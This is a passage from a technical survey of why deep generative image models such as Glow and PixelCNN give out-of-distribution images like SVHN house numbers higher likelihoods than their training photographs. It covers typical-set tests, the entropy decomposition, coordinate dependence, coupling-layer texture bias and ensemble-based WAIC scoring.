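A standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, one for each value in a CIFAR-10 image, shows how this can happen. Its log density at a point $x$ is $-\|x\|^2/2$ plus a constant, so it is highest at the centre. For a random sample, $\|x\|^2$ is a sum of 3,072 squares that average 1 each, so it is about 3,072, with a standard deviation of about 78. A typical sample therefore lies about 55 units from the centre. Its log density is about 1,536 nats below the centre's, with a standard deviation of only about 39 nats across samples.

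Samples almost never fall near the centre because the region there has so little volume. At half the typical distance from the centre, the density is $e^{1152}$ times higher than at the full distance. But a ball of half the radius has only $2^{-3072}$ of the volume, or about $e^{-2129}$. The smaller volume outweighs the higher density, and the chance that a sample lands within half the typical distance is below $e^{-977}$.

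Information theorists define the typical set as the points whose log density is close to its average:

$$\big|-\log p(x) - H(p)\big| \leq \epsilon$$

where $H(p)$ is the entropy, the average of $-\log p(x)$ over the distribution's own samples. For the Gaussian this set is a thin shell. Nalisnick and colleagues conjectured in 2019 that deep image models behave in the same way, with simple images near the dense centre and real photographs out in the shell. That would account for the all-black image that their FashionMNIST model never generates.

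The Gaussian is only an analogy, though. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020) point out in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models* that the known thin-shell results apply to special classes of distribution, such as those with independent components, and that photographs don't obviously belong to any of them. CIFAR-10 mixes plain images with busy ones, so its likelihoods spread widely. When Bomatter and colleagues used a flow-matching model trained on CIFAR-10 to score test images from CIFAR-10 and SVHN, CIFAR-10 images had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods.

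### Testing for typicality

If typical inputs have typical densities, a detector should flag densities that are too high as well as too low. The test that Nalisnick and colleagues built on this idea takes a batch of $M$ inputs and computes

$$\hat\epsilon = \left|\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\log p(x_m) - \hat H\right|$$

where $\hat H$ is the average negative log-likelihood of the training images. To set the threshold, they draw many batches of the same size from held-out genuine images and find the value that 99% of those batches stay below.

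The typical set is defined using the average log-density of the model's own samples. That average is easy to compute, but averaging over the training images instead gave markedly better detection. The two averages would agree for a perfect model. The test therefore checks whether a batch has a similar average log-density to the training data, which is not quite the same as checking whether it lies in the model's typical set.

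Averaging over a batch of $M$ images shrinks the random variation by a factor of $\sqrt{M}$ but does not change any difference between the means. With Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged 42% of pairs of house-number images and every batch of ten, at a false-alarm rate of about 1%. But if the unfamiliar data have the same average likelihood as the training data, a larger batch does not help. This happened with Glow trained on celebrity portraits, where the average likelihood of the CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of the test portraits. With a PixelCNN trained on clothing images, the test flagged only 1% of batches of 25 letters from NotMNIST, the same rate as for pairs.

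The Gaussian picture can be tested directly in a flow, because $f$ maps each image to a space where the typical set should be a shell of known radius. With Glow trained on FashionMNIST, a test based on distance from that shell flagged no batches of MNIST digits at any batch size tried, while the version based on likelihood flagged all batches of ten or more. So the digits do not sit near the centre of Glow's Gaussian, and the analogy doesn't hold literally. In ordinary Glow, the likelihood also depends on the volume term, which the distance test ignores.

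Batches are also inconvenient, since they assume that all $M$ inputs come from one source, and a monitoring system usually has to judge each input by itself. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the obvious single-input version, the distance of one log-likelihood from the training average. They also derive a bound that shows what a single input costs. If $p$ is the model and $p^*$ the data distribution, the chance that a batch of $M$ genuine inputs misses the average by $\epsilon$ or more, and so looks atypical, is at most

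$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left[\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p^*}\big(\log p(x)\big)\right]$$

The first term comes from the model's error and the second from the spread of likelihoods among genuine inputs. Larger batches reduce only the second term, which is largest when the batch size $M$ is 1. Maximum likelihood training targets the first term but does not specifically target the second.

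Even so, the single-input version fixes the most famous failure, raising the AUROC for Glow on CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.06 to 0.87. The tradeoff is false alarms on simple but genuine images. In tests by Bomatter and colleagues, the inputs it marked as most suspicious were CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds.

### Unusual inputs with a perfectly typical density

An input can have exactly the average density and still be something the model would never produce. Wang and colleagues give an example in the standard Gaussian. They pick a random point on a circle of radius $\sqrt{2}$ and repeat its two coordinates until the vector is full. The squares average 1, so the vector lies in the middle of the shell and has a typical density. But a sample of 3,072 independent numbers would not repeat itself every two places.

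Their own test looks for this kind of pattern. It reads an image as a long sequence of values and uses an autoregressive model to predict each value from the ones before it. If the model suits the image, the prediction errors should be white noise, meaning that they are uncorrelated with one another. The Box–Pierce statistic measures how far they depart from this:

$$Q = d\sum_{l=1}^{L}\hat\rho_l^{\,2}$$

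Here $d$ is the number of values and $\hat\rho_l$ is the correlation between errors $l$ places apart. For independent noise, $Q$ is close to $L$, the number of gaps examined. The repeating vector has a correlation of 1 at a gap of two places, so its $Q$ is at least 3,072. Counting only gaps that correspond to pixels in the same column improved the test for photographs.

Even a single multivariate Gaussian fitted to the raw pixels shows the same reversal as the deep models when judged by likelihood, with an AUROC of 0.02 for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. The white-noise test on the same Gaussian reaches 0.95. A failed likelihood test is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned nothing about what distinguishes its data from other data. It is also no evidence that the density is correct, because a single Gaussian is a bad model of photographs.

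The white-noise test's success may instead reflect the benchmark, since a linear model can tell these datasets apart by texture alone. Wang and colleagues then compared CIFAR-10 with only those CIFAR-100 classes whose subjects don't appear in CIFAR-10, so the images differed in content but came from the same larger collection. The test's score fell to 0.60 with the Gaussian and 0.58 with a deep autoregressive model, though a version based on VAE residuals still scored 0.84.

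Another of their experiments tests more directly whether a correct density can mislead. They trained a VAE on CIFAR-10 and treated it as the true source of images, so they could calculate a lower bound on the true log density. They made outliers by setting half of the VAE's code to zero, which moves an image towards the dense centre of the code space. These outliers tended to have a higher density than ordinary samples under the true distribution. A PixelCNN++ and an energy-based model, both trained on 80,000 samples from the VAE, also generally ranked the outliers higher, but the energy-based model separated the two groups much less than the true density did. Energy-based models had looked promising because they sometimes give unfamiliar images a lower likelihood, but in this experiment an accurate model would tend to give the outliers a higher one.

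Density-of-states estimation, the method of Morningstar and colleagues, widens the test from one number to several. In statistical physics, the density of states describes how many configurations of a system share a given value of some property, such as energy. The detector applies the same idea to properties of the model:

1. Compute several statistics for every training image. For Glow these are the log-likelihood, the Gaussian term and the volume term.
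2. Fit a smooth one-dimensional density to the values of each statistic.
3. Score a new image by adding up the logarithms of these densities, and flag it if the total is low.

The centre of a Gaussian fails this test because practically no sample has the same log density. The method also works on the portraits for which the original typicality test failed. A log-likelihood is a sum, so two images can have the same total but different terms. The totals for CIFAR-10 images and the portraits overlap, but the two sets separate clearly when plotted by their Gaussian and volume terms. Replacing the separate densities with a support vector machine raised the AUROC from 0.63 to 0.95.

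That gain seems to depend on the model, since the flow-matching model of Bomatter and colleagues improved only from 0.69 to 0.72 on the same pair of datasets. The method still marked plain CIFAR-10 photographs as highly suspicious because the likelihood remains one of its statistics.

Bomatter and colleagues drop the likelihood. They trace an image back to its noise point, whose 3,072 coordinates should look like independent draws from a one-dimensional standard Gaussian. One statistic checks the shape of the coordinates' distribution, another checks for correlations, and the detector uses the worse of the two results. House numbers leave visible patterns in the noise, so the same network that assigns them a higher likelihood than photographs thus contains enough information to recognise them. The method is again weak on plain backgrounds, which the network fails to turn into proper noise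 even in genuine CIFAR-10 images.

*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) criticizes most earlier methods for reducing a model to one or a few numbers. Its own method keeps the likelihood at every node of a probabilistic circuit, a model that builds a distribution from nested sums and products of simple ones. The method judges batches of inputs, so it leaves open the problem of judging a single input.

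### Entropy and the direction of the reversal

Typical sets explain why high density and frequent sampling can come apart. They don't say which unfamiliar datasets will score too high. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem (2021), in *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, answer this with a short calculation. Let $q$ be the distribution of the unfamiliar data. Its average log-likelihood under the model $p$ is

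$$\mathbb{E}_q[\log p(x)] = \mathbb{E}_q\!\left[\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right] + \mathbb{E}_q[\log q(x)] = -\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - H(q)$$

The same holds for the training distribution $p^*$. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap that Bishop's rule needs to be positive:

$$\mathbb{E}_{p^*}[\log p] - \mathbb{E}_q[\log p] = \mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) - \mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p) + H(q) - H(p^*)$$

Training reduces $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,p)$, which is zero for a perfect model. The first term is large when the unfamiliar data differ greatly from the model's, which helps detection. But the entropy difference depends only on the two datasets, and if the unfamiliar data have much lower entropy, it can outweigh the other terms.

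Suppose that the model is perfect and the training data follow the standard Gaussian $N(0, I)$ in 3,072 dimensions, while the unfamiliar data follow $N(0, 0.25\,I)$, which has half the standard deviation. Then

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = \tfrac{3072}{2}\,(0.25 - 1 - \ln 0.25) \approx 977, \qquad H(q) - H(p^*) = \tfrac{3072}{2}\ln 0.25 \approx -2{,}129$$

and the gap is 977 − 2,129 = −1,152 nats. These are the same three numbers as in the half-distance ball: the 1,152 nats come from density, the 2,129 from volume and the 977 from mass. The two datasets could hardly be easier to tell apart, since one lies about 55 units from the centre and the other about 28. The likelihood still ranks them the wrong way round.

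A difference between averages could come from a few extreme cases, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also compare individual inputs. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random unfamiliar input has a higher likelihood than a random genuine one with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$, where $\mu$ is the size of the reversed gap and $\sigma^2$ is the sum of the two variances of the log-likelihood. In the Gaussian example, $\sigma^2$ is 1,632, so the probability is at least 99.8% and the AUROC is close to zero. Swapping the two datasets produces a gap of 2,479 + 2,129 = 4,608 nats in the right direction, which makes detection trivial. The 2018 experiments showed the same asymmetry between SVHN and CIFAR-10.

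It is harder to say how much of the real gap this explains. Nobody can measure the entropy of photographs directly. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem infer that SVHN has lower entropy because its images look simpler, and compression-based corrections estimate that simplicity from file size. The decomposition is also an identity that holds for any model, good or bad, so its agreement with the results cannot show that the model is good.

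The KL term has the opposite effect. If the distribution of photographs cannot produce a house number, a perfect model gives house numbers zero density, and $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)$ is infinite, which no difference in entropy can outweigh. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem concede that the finite likelihoods seen in practice suggest a problem with the fit, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath reject the typical-set account on similar grounds.

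### What happens when house numbers get noisier

If house numbers get a high likelihood because their entropy is low, raising their entropy should lower it. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, added Gaussian noise to SVHN images and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA. Without noise, detection failed almost completely. The AUROC was close to 1 once the standard deviation of the noise passed about 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. That is less than three of the 256 grey levels, which is far too little to hide the digits.

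Normalisation alone nearly predicts this large effect. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 has an entropy of 3.40 bits per dimension in the units used for image likelihoods. Images with this noise added have at least as much entropy, and no normalised model can average fewer bits than the entropy of the data. Any model must therefore average at least 3.40 bits per dimension on noisy house numbers, close to the 3.464 that the 2018 study's Glow model averaged on CIFAR-10. Raising the standard deviation to about 0.0104 would force the averages into the expected order, whatever had caused the reversal. The experiment confirms that entropy can control the ranking, but it doesn't establish that the model's density for clean house numbers was right.

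In practice, a detector has no labels showing which images are unfamiliar, so it can't add noise only to those. Kim and Yoon instead vary the noise according to each image's similarity to the training data. They encode the test image with a ResNet-152 classifier pretrained on ImageNet and find its highest similarity $\lambda$ to the stored features of the training images. They then add noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is fixed, and use a flow to compute the noisy image's likelihood. Images unlike the training data get more noise and so a lower likelihood.

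In a second version they threw the image away and gave the flow only the noise. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the AUROCs were:

| Score | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Flow likelihood of the original image | 0.026 |
| Flow likelihood of the image with added noise | 0.992 |
| Flow likelihood of the noise alone | 0.994 |
| Similarity $\lambda$ alone, without the flow | 0.995 |

Kim and Yoon interpret the third result as a sign that a flow's likelihoods depend mainly on entropy and little on what an image depicts. The last row suggests a simpler explanation, that the encoder has already separated the two datasets and its output sets the noise level. The flow's likelihood then reflects that noise level, so any score that falls steadily as noise grows would work as well.

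To test whether the flow adds anything, they replaced $\lambda$ with random numbers that separate the datasets only moderately, with an AUROC of about 0.76. Adding the flow raised this to 0.82 for SVHN against CIFAR-10. But the likelihood of the unmodified image already scores 0.997 in this easy direction, so the procedure discarded most of the flow's information for telling the datasets apart here.

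### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh's argument doesn't depend on high dimensions or unequal entropies. They start from the principle that, given unlimited data and a perfect model, whether an object is judged anomalous should not depend on how it is represented. An invertible change of coordinates keeps all the information about an object, so a perfect classifier would give the same answer before and after. Density doesn't meet this standard, because a change of coordinates can stretch some regions more than others and so change their relative densities.

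In one dimension, a few lines are enough to show it. Let $x$ have density $p(x) = 2x$ between 0 and 1, so that 0.9 is nine times as dense as 0.1. The cumulative distribution function, which gives the mass below each point, is $F(x) = x^2$. Use $z = F(x)$ as the new coordinate, and the density becomes

$$p_Z(z) = \frac{p(x)}{F'(x)} = \frac{2x}{2x} = 1$$

Every point now has the same density. Bishop's rule can't rank the points, and a typicality test passes all of them because every log density equals the average. Recording $x^4$ instead gives a density of $1/(2x^2)$, which is 0.6 at the point originally recorded as 0.9 and 50 at the point originally recorded as 0.1. This reverses the original ranking, although the objects and their frequencies have not changed.

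The same trick works in any number of dimensions. For almost any positive score $s(x)$ that one cares to choose, Le Lan and Dinh construct new coordinates in which the density at each point *equals* that score. They need to alter only the last coordinate, replacing it with

$$z_D = \int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\dots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

Requiring a standard form, such as the Gaussian that a flow maps its data to, doesn't prevent this in two or more dimensions. They prove that for any two points, some continuous invertible map swaps their densities and leaves the overall distribution unchanged.

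Images come in fixed coordinates, and a proof that bad coordinates exist doesn't show that pixel values are bad ones. But pixel values are a convention, shaped by camera sensors, processing and downsampling. Image files record brightness on a curved scale, and recovering the light intensity means raising each value to a power of roughly 2.2. If one image has values around 0.2 and another around 0.8, that conversion shifts the difference in their log densities by $1.2 \times \ln 4 \times 3072$, or about 5,100 nats, in favour of the darker one. The gap between house numbers and photographs under Glow was about 2,300 nats. Those two datasets have similar average brightness, so this conversion need not undo their reversal, but the calculation does show that an ordinary choice of format can shift log density differences by amounts comparable to that gap.

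Le Lan and Dinh also built an example in ordinary colour values. Nearly all the pixels in their image are shades of black, and a few are pure white. The black shades are about a thousand times as common but spread over a thousand times the volume of colour space, so both have a density of about 0.001. A viewer would notice the white pixels at once, but even with the exact density, Bishop's rule would flag only a certain dark grey, whose density is a tenth that of the black shades and white.

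Using probabilities instead of densities solves only part of the problem. A PixelCNN assigns a probability to each possible digital image, and relabelling the images doesn't change that probability. But the choice of coordinates still affects the rounding, which determines whether two nearly identical shades count as one value or two. The ratio of two densities stays the same under any change of coordinates, because the change scales both by the same factor, but it requires a second distribution.

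All of this assumes that the data distribution has positive density everywhere. Where the density is exactly zero, no invertible map of this kind can make it positive, and house numbers seem to have zero density under the distribution of photographs. Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even the slightest Gaussian noise to the photographs would make the two distributions overlap. That is formally true, but the resulting density at house numbers would be tiny. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and every possible photograph differs from a given house number by at least 20 levels per value, in root mean square. The log density at the house number is then at least 614,000 nats below the peak that the noise creates around a single photograph. In pixel coordinates, a correct density would be far lower at that house number than at any typical photograph, and Bishop's rule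 would detect it.

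## The view that the learned density is wrong

The opposing view is that the true density at an image of a house number is zero, so a model that assigns house numbers higher density than photographs has learned the wrong density. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) defend this view in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*. They argue against the typical-set account, then show how small an error in the learned density can produce this ranking.

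### Do photographs and house numbers overlap?

On the typical-set account, images of house numbers lie inside the support of CIFAR-10, so the source of the CIFAR-10 photographs would eventually produce one. Zhang and colleagues find this implausible and point to two odd consequences. If the supports overlap, some inputs could have come from either source, so no detector can be perfect. A wrong model can also detect out-of-distribution inputs better than the right one. To demonstrate the second, they treated a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10 as the true source and briefly trained a smaller Glow on 40,000 of its samples. The smaller model fitted worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but distinguished celebrity portraits from the source's images slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.98 against 0.96.

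Neither consequence is a strong objection to the view that density is the wrong score. The wide and narrow Gaussians of the entropy example overlap everywhere, yet distance from the centre separates their samples almost perfectly. And anyone who holds this view has no reason to expect a more accurate density to improve detection.

A further objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. If a coin lands heads 75% of the time, typical sequences of 100 flips have about 75 heads, so the typical set leaves out the most likely sequence, 100 heads. Replacing one sequence that has exactly 75 heads with the all-heads sequence keeps the set the same size but raises its probability, because all heads is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as likely as the sequence it replaces. The typical set is therefore not the only small set that holds nearly all the probability. This objection is correct,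 but 100 heads in a row would still be suspicious, because a two-headed coin would produce them every time.

The positive argument is that nobody would expect CIFAR-10's source to produce a house number, even in infinitely many draws. Zhang and colleagues concede that this is untestable. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) offers indirect evidence. Just and Ghosal found a plane that completely separates FashionMNIST from MNIST. No plane they tried separated CIFAR-10 from SVHN, but a network with only three hidden units correctly classified 99.1% of SVHN's house numbers and 95.6% of CIFAR-10's photographs. They also point out that two datasets can have equal means, and one a smaller variance, without overlapping. For example, a small ball in the hole of a ring can share the ring's centre without touching it.

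However, the two overlapping Gaussians are just as easy to separate. Easy separation is therefore also consistent with the typical-set account, and it doesn't prove that the true density at images of house numbers is zero.

### How small the error can be

As with the near-grey images, a tiny error can give unfamiliar images a high density while barely worsening the model's fit. Zhang and colleagues show this by counting. Suppose a source produces a million different images, all equally likely. If a model moves 1% of its mass onto 10,000 impossible images, each becomes slightly more likely than a genuine image, yet the average log-likelihood of genuine images falls by only 0.01 nats. With 100 impossible images, moving a ten-thousandth of the mass is enough to make each more likely than a genuine one. The argument requires the unfamiliar images to be few compared with the familiar ones. This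 is plausible when the unfamiliar images are house numbers, because there are far more ways to fill an image with texture than with smooth patches.

In *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2020) use the architecture to explain why the error favours house numbers in particular.

### How a flow scores a picture it has never seen

Glow and its predecessor RealNVP consist mainly of affine coupling layers. Each layer splits its input into a visible part $x_v$ and a hidden part $x_h$. A network reads the visible part and outputs a shift $t$ and a scale $s$ for every hidden value:

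$$y_h = \big(x_h + t(x_v)\big)\odot \exp\big(s(x_v)\big), \qquad y_v = x_v$$

The layer adds the sum of the scales $s$ to the log-likelihood, so training favours large scales. But a large scale also magnifies the residual $x_h + t$, and the Gaussian at the end of the flow penalises large values. A large scale therefore raises the likelihood only if $-t$ closely predicts the hidden pixels $x_h$.

A simplified calculation shows how much accuracy is worth. If the prediction misses a hidden value by $r$ and the result goes straight to the Gaussian, that value contributes

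$$s - \tfrac{1}{2}\,r^2\exp(2s)$$

plus a constant. The best scale is $s = -\ln|r|$, which gives $-\ln|r| - \tfrac12$. Halving the error therefore adds $\ln 2$ nats, or exactly one bit. House numbers beat photographs by about one bit per dimension in the 2018 experiments, which is what one would expect if the flow predicted their pixels with about half the error.

Images are usually divided in a checkerboard pattern, so every hidden pixel has visible neighbours. Kirichenko and colleagues trained a small RealNVP on images of clothing and found that it predicted the hidden pixels well for both clothing and handwritten digits. The scales were largest in flat patches, where a pixel surrounded by black is almost certainly black. That rule holds for nearly any picture, and it helps most with smooth ones.

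The flow has a second way to predict pixels. In another experiment, each layer hid either the top or the bottom half of the image, which removed most of the information from neighbouring pixels. A network trained only on clothing can't predict one half of a digit from the other, and the first layer predicted poorly. But the second and third layers reproduced the hidden halves of digits almost perfectly, because the first layer encodes information about the top half in the bottom half and the second layer retrieves it. Kirichenko and colleagues call this co-adaptation. It works on unfamiliar images because it copies pixels and requires no knowledge of clothes.

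The flow does learn what its training images depict. The group used a RealNVP trained on portraits to encode an image of a house number, replaced the part of the code for a central square with random values, and decoded the result. The decoded image had a face in the square, and the rest of the house number was almost unchanged. This helps explain how a model can generate only faces and still give house numbers a high likelihood.

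### Changing the masks, the network and the input

If the reversal occurs because pixels are easy to predict, making them harder to predict should weaken it. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three masks in otherwise identical flows. With a checkerboard mask, unfamiliar digits scored above clothing, and unfamiliar house numbers scored above portraits. Hiding half of the image at a time improved the ranking, but the unfamiliar images still scored higher on average. The third mask hid one quadrant at a time, in a cycle that forces information through several layers before it returns to where it started. With this mask, clothing scored above digits on average, but house numbers still scored slightly above portraits.

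They also narrowed the networks inside the coupling layers, so that all information had to pass through a few numbers. On FashionMNIST, they tried widths of 100, 50 and 10. Clothing received a higher likelihood than digits at every width, and narrowing the network lowered the likelihood of digits without changing that of clothing. With portraits, narrowing helped, but house numbers again scored slightly higher. They published these comparisons as histograms, without AUROCs.

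The largest improvement came from training the flow on features instead of pixels. The group extracted 1,792 features from each image with EfficientNet, a classifier trained on ImageNet.

| Flow trained on | Unfamiliar images | AUROC, pixels | AUROC, features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.9999 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 0.9999 |

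The features have more than half as many dimensions as the pixels, so high dimensionality alone can't explain the failure on pixels. But this experiment is only weak evidence about whether the pixel density was wrong. The classifier discards information and changes the coordinates, so the flow is estimating a different density. The labels used to train the classifier also provide information about objects that the flow never had to learn.

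### Texture without objects

The same explanation should apply beyond coupling layers, because any good image model exploits the similarity of neighbouring pixels. *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* tests this with a deliberately short-sighted PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel only from earlier ones at most three rows or columns away. Its samples have plausible texture but show no recognisable objects. These are its scores in bits per dimension, next to those of a full PixelCNN:

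| Trained on | Images scored | Full model | Local model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.12 | 3.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 3.33 | 3.35 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST | 2.78 | 2.89 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.50 | 1.49 |

What the full model learns beyond this small neighbourhood improves the score of a CIFAR-10 photograph by 0.13 bits per dimension, or about 400 bits per image. It does not improve the score of SVHN house numbers, but they already score more than 3,400 bits higher because of texture alone, so the 400 bits are too few to close the gap. Dividing the full model's likelihood by the local model's removes the contribution of texture, and *On the Out-of-distribution Generalization of Probabilistic Image Modelling* reports that this raises the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.113 to 0.969.

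Schirrmeister, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks through Hierarchies of Distributions*, also found that texture dominates the likelihood in Glow. A Fourier transform splits an image into amplitudes, which describe how much fine and coarse detail it has, and phases, which largely determine where the edges fall. In one test, they combined the amplitudes of one image with the phases of another. The result looks like the image that supplied the phases, but its likelihood had a rank correlation above 0.8 with that of the image that supplied the amplitudes, and less than 0.05 with that of the other.

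They also trained separate Glow models on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN and 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection of small pictures. Every pair of models ranked images almost identically, with correlations above 0.96. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that each model has learned the density of its own data. The SVHN model was trained only on house numbers, so it has no information about which photographs of frogs or trucks are common, yet it ranks images almost as the CIFAR-10 model does. Both must be assigning higher density to smoother images in general.

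A bias that comes from the architecture is the same in every training run. This also explains why averaging five Glow models barely changed the gap in the 2018 experiments.

### A prior with the wrong shape

Kamoi and Kobayashi (2019), in *Likelihood Assignment for Out-of-Distribution Inputs in Deep Generative Models*, suspect another part of the model, the prior. This is the simple distribution over codes that a flow or VAE turns into images. The prior is usually a single Gaussian, while real collections often fall into clusters, such as shoes and trousers. A continuous invertible map can't split one connected region into two separate ones, so some density remains between the clusters.

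They demonstrated this with two Gaussian clusters in a plane and outliers in the gap between them. A flow with a Gaussian prior gave the data an average log-likelihood of −3.25 and the outliers −4.87. With a prior made of two Gaussians, the outliers fell to −40.11. The true density is known here, and its log averages about −3.2 for the data and −13.5 for the outliers. The flow with the Gaussian prior was therefore within 0.1 nats of the true value on the data but almost 9 nats too high on the outliers. The two-Gaussian prior made the outliers easy to detect, but it put their log-density about 27 nats too low.

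In ten dimensions, the Gaussian prior caused the model to assign much higher likelihoods to the outliers than to the data. The true average log-likelihoods are about −14.5 for the data and −20.9 for the outliers, so the correct density would have ranked the data higher. In this artificial example, estimation error alone produces the reversal.

Kamoi and Kobayashi trained models on FashionMNIST images of trousers and sneakers and assigned each category to its own component of the prior. The average negative log-likelihood of MNIST digits rose from 1,372 to 2,680 nats with Glow and from 1,648 to 2,822 with a VAE. Training on sneakers alone with an ordinary prior had a much smaller effect on Glow and none on the VAE, so the simpler data can't explain the change. Moving the components further apart had relatively little effect on the likelihood of the clothing images.

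The size of Glow's improvement, however, may reflect the distance the experimenters chose between the two components rather than anything the model learned about digits. The components were 100 units apart, so the log-density halfway between them is 1,250 nats below either peak. The digits lost 1,308 nats, which is about what they would lose if they landed near the middle. The method also worked less well on photographs. With two clusters of similar CIFAR-10 images, it lowered the likelihood of house numbers, but only slightly in Glow.

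### Why ensembles were expected to expose the error

If a model's density far from the data is a product of extrapolation, models that start from different random weights might extrapolate differently. Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, turn this disagreement into a score, based on the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion:

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x) = \mathbb{E}_\theta\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big] - \mathrm{Var}_\theta\big[\log p_\theta(x)\big]$$

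The mean and variance are taken over separately trained models. An input scores low if the models find it unlikely or disagree about it.

WAIC should fail if the typical-set account is right. Choi and colleagues fitted an ensemble of Gaussians to Gaussian data and found that WAIC, like likelihood, was highest at the centre. It should therefore accept an input at the dense centre of a well-estimated density as in-distribution. Yet with five Glow models trained on CIFAR-10, WAIC raised the AUROC from 0.075 to 1.00 against SVHN and from 0.756 to 0.997 against CelebA. For VAEs trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, the gain was smaller, from 0.423 to 0.766. The group found the success puzzling and concluded that it was premature to blame typicality alone.

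WAIC subtracts a variance from a mean, so small disagreements between models can change the score a lot. A standard deviation of 48 nats between models gives a variance of about 2,300, which is enough to cancel the higher log-likelihood Glow assigns to house numbers if the models agree closely about photographs. WAIC could therefore succeed where simple averaging fails, even if all five models rank house numbers far above photographs. Its success is evidence that the density at house numbers is poorly determined, but it doesn't establish that the true density there is low.

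### Does the ranking change when the fit does not?

This view can be tested. If it is right, some other model should fit the training data about as well but rank unfamiliar images correctly. Four experiments on FashionMNIST and MNIST measured both the ranking and the fit.

| Change | AUROC before | AUROC after | Fit lost (bits per dimension) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PixelCNN++ also trained to give digits low likelihood | 0.097 | 1.000 | 0.02 |
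| Block neural autoregressive flow on rotated data | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Masked autoregressive flow on rotated data | 0.735 | 0.862 | 1.52 |
| Glow with fully connected layers | 0.15 | 0.81 | 1.9 |

The PixelCNN++ result comes from Zhang and colleagues, who added a term to the training objective that lowers the likelihood of MNIST digits. The model then detected the digits perfectly, while the average log-likelihood of clothing fell only from −1,550 to −1,562 nats. This model isn't useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs, because it was trained on the images it has to detect. But it shows that the architecture can represent a density that ranks clothing above digits and fits the clothing almost as well, and that ordinary training doesn't produce it.

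Kirichenko and colleagues had done the same with RealNVP, but the remedy was narrow. A flow they trained to separate CIFAR-10 from portraits did so, but it still gave images of house numbers about the same likelihood as CIFAR-10 photographs.

Someone who thinks density is the wrong quantity can accept all of this. Suppose the true density at digits is high but the digits hold almost no mass. Removing that mass would barely worsen the fit, and the experiment would have come out the same way. The result shows that the fit doesn't determine the ranking, which both sides can accept.

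The defender can make more use of the other three rows, because detection improved as the fit got worse. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process small neighbourhoods, with layers connected to the whole image. That weakened the preference for local texture but also produced a much poorer model of clothing. If the true density favours digits, a poorer model might well favour them less. The likelihood of clothing held steady as Kirichenko and colleagues narrowed their networks, which looks like a counterexample, but Zhang and colleagues describe such changes to a flow's layers as improving detection at the expense of likelihood.

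The rotation experiments by Just and Ghosal are harder to dismiss. They expressed each image in a new set of perpendicular axes before training. A rotation doesn't stretch space, so the true density of every image stays the same, and the objection that density depends on coordinates doesn't apply. Yet the block neural autoregressive flow gave digits a slightly higher log-density than clothing before the rotation (1,943 nats against 1,906) and a much lower one afterwards (674 against 1,406). At least one of the learned densities must be badly wrong at the digits. A defender of the learned density can reply that the unrotated model fits clothing better and may be the more accurate of the two.

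Just and Ghosal also found no reversal between CIFAR-10 and SVHN when they used a single Gaussian with full covariance, which separated the two datasets perfectly. This contradicts the AUROC of 0.02 that Wang and colleagues obtained with a Gaussian on raw pixels. Until someone explains the difference, neither result is good evidence about which images a simple density assigns higher likelihood to.

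The success of typicality tests cannot settle the dispute either. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a model gives unfamiliar images too much density, a test that flags unusually high likelihoods will catch them, whether or not the true density has a typical set that matters.

The defender's best evidence from these experiments may be that the same Glow model can fail or succeed at detection depending on which part of its likelihood is used, because the total likelihood obscured information the model contained. Glow processes an image at three scales, and Schirrmeister and colleagues found that using only the coarsest scale's contribution raised the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.088 to 0.929, without retraining.

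Another comparison by Schirrmeister and colleagues shows how weak the signal specific to the training data is. A Glow trained on the broad Tiny Images collection scores CIFAR-10 photographs at 3.41 bits per dimension. Training on CIFAR-10 itself gives 3.40, and training on both in turn gives 3.36. Learning what is specific to CIFAR-10 therefore improves these models' scores by at most about 150 bits per image, while an image of a house number gains some 3,300 bits from being easy to predict.

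## The view that a likelihood means something only against an alternative

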